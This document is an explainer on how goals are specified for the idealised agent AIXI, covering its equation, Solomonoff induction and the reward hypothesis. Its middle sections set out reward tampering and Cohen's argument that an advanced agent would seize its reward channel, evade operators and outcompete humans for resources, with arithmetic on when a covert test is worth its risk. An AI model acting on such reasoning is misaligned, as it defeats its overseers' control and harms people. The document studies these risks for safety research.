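# Goal specification for AIXI and other idealised general agents

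## How AIXI works and where its goal enters

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with almost no knowledge of its world, learns from experience, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats it rigorously, with proofs. One reading of the name is "AI" plus the Greek letter ξ (xi), the symbol for the agent's beliefs.

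AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory defines the best plan for an agent that knows the probability of every outcome of its actions. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction provides a way to predict outcomes when those probabilities are unknown. The resulting agent's only firm assumption about its world is that some computer program could generate it. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical benchmark. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a theoretical gold standard" for single agents.

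Hutter's definition specifies how the agent learns and plans but leaves its goal open. Goal specification is the study of how to define that goal.

### The loop of actions and percepts

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it sends out an action, such as a limb movement, and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation (say, a camera image) and a reward (a number). The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the next action. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history. Because the environment may depend on the whole history, an action in the first cycle can affect the percept in the thousandth.

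*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a small example. In each cycle the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, which earns an average reward of 0.5 per cycle, compared with 0.25 for guessing none or two. If the coins are biased, a different guess may be better, and an agent that keeps count will learn this and switch.

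Legg and Hutter give the agent a reward because they see problems with two other ways of specifying a goal. Building the goal in would tie each agent to one goal for life. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent that already understands language, and even a dog can be told little this way. They therefore add a channel with the simplest possible meaning, a number for how well things are going. Every such agent has the same goal in the narrow sense of maximising reward, but in the broader sense its goal is whatever brings the reward about, which depends on the environment.

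### Planning when the odds are known

Suppose for now that the agent knows its environment, μ. The best policy then comes from working backwards from the last cycle. In that cycle the agent should take the action with the highest expected reward. One cycle earlier, it should weigh each action by the reward it expects at once plus the best it can expect to get afterwards, and so on back to the present. Writing $h$ for the history, $a$ for an action and $e$ for a percept containing reward $r$, the value of standing at $h$ is

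$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h a e)\,\bigr].$$

The second term matters in chess, for example. If the only reward comes from winning a game, an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to prefer one move to another, while an agent that looks further ahead than the length of a game plays to win. Hutter (2003) gives this example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and adds that nothing in the known-environment case is new or remarkable, because knowing μ makes the problem easy.

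### Learning when they are not

Solomonoff's method takes over where μ is missing. Start with a reference machine, a universal computer $U$ that can run any program, and feed it bits chosen by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits is $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The weight of some data $x$ is the total chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

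$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Solomonoff induction gives each possible next symbol a probability equal to the weight of the data with that symbol appended, divided by the weight of the data alone. It starts from the universal prior, which gives every computable hypothesis some weight and halves that weight for each extra bit in the hypothesis's program.

The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "twice the position", which gives 10 next. It also fits the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, where $k$ is the position, which gives 58. Both rules fit the data exactly, but AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, so it puts most of its belief on 10 and a little on 58.

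Solomonoff proved that the method works very well for pure prediction. If binary data come from a computable source μ, the expected squared errors of the forecasts, summed over an infinite future, stay below $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 350 plus the constant. Since the sum is finite, the expected errors shrink towards zero.

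One technical wrinkle will matter for goals. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Their weight counts towards the data they have printed and towards no continuation of it, so the weights of the possible next symbols can add up to less than the weight of the data so far:

$$\nu(x) \ \ge\ \sum_{s} \nu(xs).$$

A probability assignment that loses probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the theory must allow semimeasures because no algorithm can determine in advance which programs define proper probabilities.

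An agent needs hypotheses about worlds that respond to it, so AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as input and output percepts. AIXI learns by discarding programs whose output disagrees with the history, while the rest keep their relative weights. If a hypothesis gives probabilities instead of definite percepts, the agent updates its weight by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened and then rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. The weighted blend of all hypotheses is itself an environment, called the mixture, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in it.

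### The equation

Replace the known μ in the planning rule with this mixture and the result is AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. In cycle $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ cycles, the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

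It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program for the reference machine $U$, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight under the universal prior.
- The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs that, fed the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so this condition throws out every program that got the past wrong. All of AIXI's learning happens here.
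- The square bracket is the reward still to come, from now until the last cycle.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each $\max$ picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose again.
- The leading $\arg\max$ returns the best action itself, where a plain $\max$ would return how much that action is worth.

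The weights need no rescaling here, since dividing everything by the same total would not change which action wins.

AIXI's percepts include rewards, so a program has to predict them along with the camera images. Two programs can predict the same images but different rewards, so AIXI has to learn what is rewarded as it learns any other regularity. Hutter's 2000 paper observes that in general we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance, and offers the theory as a formal solution to both problems. That is fair as far as the agent is concerned, but someone or something still decides when a reward arrives, and AIXI's equation doesn't constrain that decision.

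### Two programs and two actions

In a toy example, only two hypotheses remain, a short program of 3 bits and a long one of 5 bits. Their prior weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent makes one choice, between actions A and B. Action A gives a reward of 0.6 whichever program is right. Action B gives 0.4 if the short program is right and 1 if the long one is.

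A is worth 0.6. B is worth $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.52$. The agent takes A.

Now suppose that before choosing, the agent receives a percept that the long program predicted for certain and the short program gave a probability of 1/8. The short program's weight drops to $0.8 \times 1/8 = 0.1$ and the long program's stays at 0.2. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. B is now worth $1/3 \times 0.4 + 2/3 \times 1 = 0.8$, against 0.6 for A, so the agent takes B. The percept changed the agent's beliefs about which world it is in but did not change its goal.

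The same example illustrates how AIXI explores. Suppose the agent can choose whether to look for that percept. It expects to see it with probability $0.8 \times 1/8 + 0.2 = 0.3$, in which case it will take B for 0.8. If the percept doesn't appear, the long program is ruled out and the agent takes A for 0.6. Its expected reward from looking first is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.66$, which is 0.06 more than it expects without looking, so it will give up as much as 0.06 of reward for the chance to look. It does this without an added bonus for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes the general point that AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops once it is sure enough.

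If the short program is the true one, the misleading percept still occurs one time in eight. The agent then takes B and, despite reasoning perfectly, gets 0.4 instead of the 0.6 that A would have given it.

### Best on average, not best in the actual world

According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected total reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Some other agent may well do better than AIXI in any particular environment.

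The same average serves as a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter score a policy π by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is again the length of the shortest program for μ, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's value there, meaning the reward it can expect to collect. AIXI comes out on top of this scale more or less by construction, since it maximises the very average that the scale measures. So calling AIXI the most intelligent possible agent says little beyond the definition, unless one already accepts the weights. Not everyone does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies favouring simple environments. And a badly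 chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever coming to act well.

An agent that maximises its average reward over possible worlds can still get the lowest possible reward in the actual one. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds that differ only in what the first action does. In one world, action 0 leads to heaven (a reward of 1 in every later cycle) and action 1 leads to hell (a reward of 0 forever). In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that knows which world it is in collects the maximum, but an agent that doesn't know has to guess, and for either guess there is a world in which it gets nothing for the rest of its life. No learning algorithm can fix this, because the first useful evidence arrives only after the agent has made its irreversible choice.

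Legg and Hutter give a grimmer example. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but this time the man responds by pulling out a gun and shooting the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

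Both stories depend on a difference between predicting and acting. A predictor finds out the right answer even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only what follows the action it took. Hutter shows that AIXI's forecasts become accurate for the sequence of actions it actually takes. To choose well, it also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it doesn't take, and his result does not guarantee those. An agent can therefore hold a false belief forever about something it never tries, including about what would earn it reward.

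### What the designer sets

According to Hutter, the equation determines everything AIXI does once we fix any finite sets of actions and percepts, any reasonable reference machine and any large finite lifetime. The reward is not on that list because it comes from outside the agent, so anyone who wants AIXI to do something in particular has to choose the reward as a fourth item.

The first place the goal enters is the reward, or whatever replaces it. In standard AIXI, the designer specifies the goal from outside the agent, by arranging some part of the world, perhaps a person with a button or a sensor wired to a counter, to send the right rewards at the right times. Hutter says he chose this setup because humans will be the agent's environment, and we want to be the ones who say what is good. Wyeth and Hutter instead put the goal inside the agent. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility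 function $u$, which gives each complete history a number, and the agent maximises the expected value of $u$. The percepts then need not contain a reward. The main restriction is that $u$ must be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility as closely as one likes.

Until the evidence settles a question, which sometimes never happens, the prior determines which explanation of the rewards AIXI believes. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and program length depends on the choice of reference machine.

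The horizon and the discounting of later rewards are part of the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that spends 80 cycles experimenting at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it is behind by about 900 to 936, so which agent did better depends on how many cycles are counted. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay, but the designer must still choose how fast it shrinks. At 0.95 per cycle, the agent plans about 20 cycles ahead and gives little weight to anything later.

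Having no horizon is worse, because the agent can put off its reward for ever. Hutter imagines a worker who, after working for k days in a row, may take up to k² days off, with a reward of 1 for each day off and nothing for working. If the worker has 110 days to live, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. With no last day, working one more day always makes the holiday longer, so the worker never takes it and gets no reward.

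The last choice is the sets of actions and percepts. Hutter expects this choice to introduce little bias as long as the sets are large and simple. It matters more when specifying a goal, because a utility function over histories can depend on a fact about the world only if the percepts reflect it. The set-up also assumes that the agent and its world interact only through actions and percepts, which is not true of any physical machine.

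The task is to make these choices so that the agent does what its designer intended. "Make diamonds" is a good test goal because a diamond is a definite arrangement of carbon atoms. This leaves little doubt about what the designer wants, so the difficulty is conveying it to the agent.

Nobody can build AIXI, but it is useful for studying goal specification because limited computing power cannot explain its failures. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, since it is already a challenge to say exactly what those problems are. A real machine that fails to make diamonds may have searched too shallowly or had too little memory. AIXI has no such limits, so if it makes no diamonds, the fault must lie in the specification, meaning everything the designer chose: reward or utility, prior, horizon and channels.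 However, a specification that succeeds with AIXI could still fail in a machine that has to take shortcuts.

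## Giving the goal as a reward signal

With a reward signal, the designer doesn't have to describe the goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes three steps: constructing a signal that expresses how satisfied we are with the agent, designing an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and ensuring that the agent gets more reward by doing the intended task than it could in any other way. AIXI is an algorithm for the second step. For the first, a designer who wants diamonds could hire someone to inspect the agent's output each evening and type in a number. That person could do this without defining a diamond, as long as they could recognise one. The third step is the hard one, because the agent could also get reward by taking over the keyboard and entering the numbers itself.

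### What a sum of rewards can express

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. This statement is too loose to prove or refute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) made it precise by treating a goal as a preference between lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to different finite histories. They proved which preferences a sum of rewards can express.

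Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility.

- Completeness: the goal ranks any two lotteries, or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third lottery.
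- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A goal that meets all four conditions has a utility function whose expected value is higher for the better lottery. This utility can be turned into rewards by giving the agent the change in utility at each step. If the utility of the history goes from 0 to 3 to 4 to 9, the rewards are 3, 1 and 5, which add up to 9. AIXI can work with these rewards because its environments may use the whole history to produce the next percept. However, a person giving the rewards by hand would need to remember the whole history perfectly.

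Most reinforcement learning uses rewards that depend only on the latest step, and for these Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two different histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by some factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. All five conditions hold exactly when there is a reward $r$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

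so that a history beginning with $t$ is worth the reward for $t$ plus the discounted worth of the rest. A night watchman who should always take a different route from the night before breaks this condition. Neither route is good in itself, so no reward for tonight's route alone can be right, but a reward based on both nights can.

Other goals break one of the original four conditions, and adding memory does not fix that. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as it can while keeping expected accidents to at most one a year. Plan A earns 10 with no accidents. Plan B earns 20 with two expected accidents, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or the taxis stay in the garage. A earns 5 on average, while B earns 10 with one expected accident, which is within the limit, so the firm now prefers B, a reversal that the independence condition forbids.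 *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis also rules out goals whose parts we cannot compare or trade off against each other.

The goal of making as many diamonds as possible has none of these problems. But the theorem is about preferences over histories, which are made of observations. Bowling and colleagues allow these to be the designer's observations, and the designer may see more than the agent does. Even so, a piece of glass that fools the designer counts the same as a diamond.

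### Two explanations of the same rewards

Reward tampering, which many authors call wireheading, means interfering with the process that delivers the reward instead of doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as one kind of reward hacking, a broader term that also covers cases where the reward correctly measures what the designer chose to measure, but that is a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the rule that turns inputs into reward and falsifying the inputs.

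*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly $10^{16}$. This is a small version of what researchers call a delusion box. Ordinary play earns far less, so a reward maximiser should head for the tile.

The demo's author put the tile there, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for such an opening by itself. Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. The box is always right, which sets aside the problem of measuring what we want. A camera reads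 the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses fit all of the agent's past rewards. The one Cohen calls distal is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal one is that it is the number the camera records. They predict different rewards if someone holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

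The argument that this leads to disaster uses six assumptions, each of which Cohen defends in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its world, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human does. Cohen imagines an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must guess early on what scores points and then test its guess. He says in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that the key insight was that if people can work out possible answers to the question of where reward comes from, a very advanced agent will notice them too.

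The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will gather information when the information is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. AIXI satisfies both assumptions by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and values information correctly.

The agent must also not start with a large bias against the proximal hypothesis. An agent that has only seen chessboards would have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell. Cohen expects the bias to be small in agents that do useful work in the real world. They already have to understand computers and cameras, so describing one particular camera as the source of reward adds little complexity.

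Fourth, the agent can test the two hypotheses with a simple experiment. It covers the lens with its sheet of paper, receives the reward written on the paper, and drops the distal hypothesis. From then on, it has reason to control the camera's input.

The fifth assumption is that if we can find no theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it. Here the agent has to secure the camera permanently. Cohen doesn't expect it to settle for a simple trick such as taping a card to the lens, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent also never has enough security. If the chance of losing its reward over the next million years is one in a million, it can still gain by reducing that to one in ten million, perhaps with a defence against comets. All this takes resources that people also need. The last assumption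 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in a winnable contest, so people would probably lose the contest for those resources.

The box was perfect throughout. The argument only needs its number to reach the agent by way of something physical.

### What a test costs

The value of testing is easy to work out in a small case. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step for 1,000 steps, and the reward channel can carry at most 1. The agent can spend one step holding up a card marked 1. If the distal hypothesis is true, it earns nothing in that step and has lost 0.9. If the proximal one is true, it can collect 1 instead of 0.9 in every step, a gain of 100 in all. Writing $p$ for the probability of the proximal hypothesis, the test pays when

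$$100\,p > 0.9\,(1-p), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{0.9}{100.9} \approx 0.9\%.$$

For AIXI, this threshold can be stated as a difference in program length, since each extra bit halves a program's weight. If only the distal and proximal hypotheses are left, the test is worthwhile when the proximal program is six bits longer (odds of 1 to 64 for the proximal hypothesis) but not when it is seven bits longer (1 to 128). Doubling the agent's lifetime doubles what it stands to gain, which offsets one more bit. With a lifetime of a million steps, the test is worthwhile even when the proximal program is 16 bits longer. With only five steps left, the agent would need to think the proximal hypothesis at least 64% likely for the test to be worthwhile.

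This calculation ignores the possibility that the operators notice the test. If, under either hypothesis, there is a 1% risk that they respond by switching the agent off for the rest of its 1,000 steps, the threshold rises from 0.9% to about 10%. If the risk is much above 10%, holding up the card is not worthwhile even for an agent that is certain of the proximal hypothesis, because it risks losing about 900 in reward to gain 100. Supervision can therefore work in this example, helped by the high reward the agent gets for behaving honestly. An agent that normally earns 0.5 per step has five times as much to gain and less to lose.

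Cohen would reply that the cost of a test means the lowest cost of any available test. Saying that a very advanced agent has no low-cost, inconspicuous way to find out is a claim about everything the agent might think of, so an operator can't know the 1% and 10% figures.

Capping the reward may also reduce what an agent can gain by tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested this idea on agents with a reward modelled on bodily needs, whose total has a provable upper limit. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and in both tasks the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked, so a perfect planner that knew the environment would have solved it. These agents tampered because they were not ideal planners, whereas Cohen's argument concerns agents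 that are close to ideal.

### When no agent can tell true reward from false

AIXI pursues the reward it observes. A better-motivated agent might pursue the reward its designer meant to give, and treat the observed reward as evidence about that. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that the better motive is not enough. In their model every state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

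$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr).$$

The model covers both deliberate tampering and accidents. In one example, a real agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, scoring highly while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. They show that if the true reward and the corruption can be any functions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

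The proof pairs any world with a mirror world, which replaces each true reward $x$ by $1-x$ and adjusts the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of $g$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t-g$ in the mirror. For example, if the best policy earns 100 over 100 steps and the worst earns 0, an agent that earns 80 in one world earns 20 in the other, where its regret is 80. No agent can guarantee more than 50 in both worlds, and an agent could get that on average by tossing a coin to choose between the best policy and the worst.

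The house robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but the rewards it has observed are also consistent with the shower's reward being correct and the reward for baking cakes being false.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption cuts any connection between true and observed reward. Their more worrying result holds even when they limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and make high rewards common. Under these restrictions, an agent can still do almost as badly as possible in some classes of worlds with as few as two corrupt states. With 100 states at risk of corruption, the long-run regret is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

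That figure applies both to the agent that tries to maximise observed reward and to the one that tries to maximise true reward. After exploring, the second agent settles in the state whose observed reward it takes as the best evidence of high true reward. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes there will correct its judgement.

A Bayesian agent might still do well on average if its prior is right about which rewards to trust. The theorem rules out a guarantee and implies that any confidence the agent has in its rewards must come from the designer's assumptions.

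### Feedback that escapes the theorem

These agents get trapped because they learn about the reward of a state only while they are in it, so no other evidence can contradict a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another.

Suppose there are two states, at most one of which corrupts the information the agent receives there. In both states, the agent is told that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This report must be true, because a false one would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner in the same world receives information about each state only in that state. It observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so it can rule out only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards, the one in which both observations are wrong.

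More generally, suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can judge each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, which is enough for a majority vote to give the correct reward. If the agent aims to maximise true reward, its average regret then shrinks to zero.

Ordinary reward meets this condition only when there is no corruption at all. Watching a person act helps somewhat, but mostly reveals the value of states within a few steps' reach. Everitt and colleagues think stories and careful human evaluations could meet it under reasonably realistic assumptions. Both can cover any state. An agent can hear stories almost anywhere, and it could receive the evaluations back in a secure laboratory. Using several sources together is safer still. For example, the robot can leave the shower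 and ask someone in the kitchen about the true value of showering.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false in AIXI's world of heaven and hell, where the first action is irreversible. It also assumes that the number of corrupt states stays small whatever the agent does, which is plausible for a faulty sensor but less so for an agent that can take over a laboratory. Cohen's essay dismisses richer feedback for much the same reason. Evaluations and demonstrations also reach the agent through a physical channel, and an agent that has to learn how its world works will consider the hypothesis that its goal is to control that channel.

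### Which assumption to deny

Some critics reject the conclusion of the 2022 argument because they deny that training with reward produces a system that tries to get reward. This objection concerns trained systems, so it doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

The assumption that an agent will rationally test its hypotheses is easier to drop, at least in theory. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each action by the worst forecast among its plausible hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by trying out wireheading to see which hypothesis is right. The pessimistic agent doesn't try it, because if the benign hypothesis is true, wireheading will leave its operators dissatisfied and earn little reward. Cohen, who helped design this agent, takes it as proof that the assumption can fail, but he doubts that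 normal progress in reinforcement learning would produce such an agent by accident.

Cohen's interviewers at Hear This Idea suggested teaching the agent that the camera doesn't count, by covering the lens a few times during training and telling the agent to disregard the result. Cohen answered that telling it requires another signal, say from a button, and then a new proximal hypothesis fits the data: reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This hypothesis is only a little longer than the old one. Cohen allows that enough such additions might make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis, and he would like to see people try. By the arithmetic above, however, each added bit offsets only one doubling of the agent's lifetime.

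The essay's rough odds are Cohen's own judgement. Even leaning deliberately towards optimism, he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent would break at least one assumption if its builders weren't trying to avoid the problem. There is less to argue about for AIXI, because the hypotheses and the planning are built in. The open questions are how heavily its prior weights the proximal hypothesis, how much reward it must give up, at minimum, to test that hypothesis, and whether its actions could let it take control of the reward channel.

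### Reward as a message

Another objection, made by a commenter on the launch announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, concerns the set-up itself. In practice, a designer sends a reward to bring about some desired behaviour, but AIXI's equation does not represent what the designer meant. The commenter is therefore not surprised that AIXI-like agents hack their reward, since the problem they solve does not require the reward to convey anything. The commenter would model the situation as an assistance game, in which the agent tries to serve a person whose wishes it has to infer. People manage to learn what others want even though they know that they perceive the world only through their senses.

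The commenter also thinks this explains why developers today train AI with short episodes and fairly secure reward channels. In the commenter's view, rewards do convey what developers want under those conditions, and developers would have reason to keep it that way as they move to longer tasks.

Others had already tried to build the distinction into the agent. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) propose an extension of AIXI that uses rewards only to start learning values, and then values states of the world. They compare this to raising a child and concede that they cannot prove it safe. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) have the agent learn a utility function from its reward, and they restrict its actions so that it has no incentive to wirehead.

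Cohen comes closest to an answer in his case against richer feedback, where he argues that the kind of information about the goal matters less than its having to come through a physical channel. This works well against an agent whose goal is to receive certain messages. It seems weaker against one that aims to fulfil a person's wishes and treats the messages only as evidence of them. Forging messages would gain that agent nothing, just as nobody finds out the time by moving the hands of a clock. But the agent can still misread a message garbled by someone else or by its own sensors. Its designer has to tell it how messages depend on wishes, and if that relation could be anything at all, the mirror-world proof applies again.

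## Giving the goal as a function of what the agent sees and does

A designer can remove the reward channel and give the agent a utility function to apply to its history of actions and observations. If the goal concerns diamonds, the function might run a fixed image-recognition program on every camera image and count the diamonds it detects. Nobody enters a score, so the agent has no reward input to take over.

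The drawback is that the designer has to write the recognition program before the agent starts, whereas an inspector only needs to be able to recognise a diamond when they see one. The agent also keeps the same goal throughout its life, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid when they chose rewards.

### A general agent without rewards

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a family of agents modelled on AIXI. Each has a prior $\rho$ over programs, a utility function $u$ on histories, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$, which is the weight that an agent deciding at step $t$ puts on utility at step $k$. Writing $|h|$ for the number of steps in a history $h$, and $o$ for an observation, the value of $h$ is

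$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao).$$

This is AIXI's planning rule with $u(h)$ in place of the reward. AIXI is the case where $u(h)$ is the latest reward and $\rho$ is the universal prior.

The designer can choose $u$, but still cannot express the taxi firm's limit on expected accidents, because these agents also maximise an expected value.

### Knowledge as a goal

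*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) used this freedom to define an agent that needs no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world completely. In Ring and Orseau's version, the agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history $h$. This weight stays the same if all of those programs predicted the latest percept, but halves if the percept rules out half of them by weight. Because a lower weight means higher utility, the agent looks for experiments whose results it can't predict.

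The definition works for deterministic worlds but has a flaw in noisy ones. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau says the agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Suppose all the remaining hypotheses treat the picture as a series of fair coin tosses. Each toss halves $\rho(h)$ however it lands, but gives no evidence about which hypothesis is right.

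Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by changing what counts as knowledge. If $w$ stands for the agent's weights on its hypotheses, the utility of a percept $e$ is the drop in uncertainty it causes,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid e),$$

where Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The television leaves the weights where they were and earns nothing. An experiment that settles which of two equally likely hypotheses is true earns one bit, and repeating it earns no more. Orseau and colleagues show that this agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, which is the guarantee that AIXI lacks. It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

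Some hypotheses cannot be tested right away. *AIXIjs* gives the example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no experiment can refute before then.

### Why the utility needs a ceiling

There are functions on histories that the agent can't maximise. One is the number of diamonds, which seems the obvious utility function for the test goal. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that if a utility function on percepts has no upper limit, and a program can find percepts that guarantee a score above any given number, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, so the agent has no way to choose between policies.

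The trouble comes from hypotheses of the form "compute a certain huge number, then show the agent that many diamonds". A few extra bits cost a program little of its prior weight but can describe a vastly larger number. If a 300-bit program shows the agent $2^{1000}$ diamonds, it adds $2^{-300} \times 2^{1000} = 2^{700}$ diamonds to the expected total. De Blanc's proof turns this into a sum that never settles:

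- For any number $m$, a search program can find a percept sequence worth at least $m$. It tries all the candidates in parallel, giving each one more and more computing time, until one passes.
- Joining this search to any program that prints a number produces an environment. The environment computes the number and then feeds the agent a sequence worth at least that much, whatever the agent does.
- Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints. $B(n)$ overtakes every computable function infinitely often, including the one that bounds how fast the prior weights of these environments shrink. Each time it does, utility times weight is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite total.

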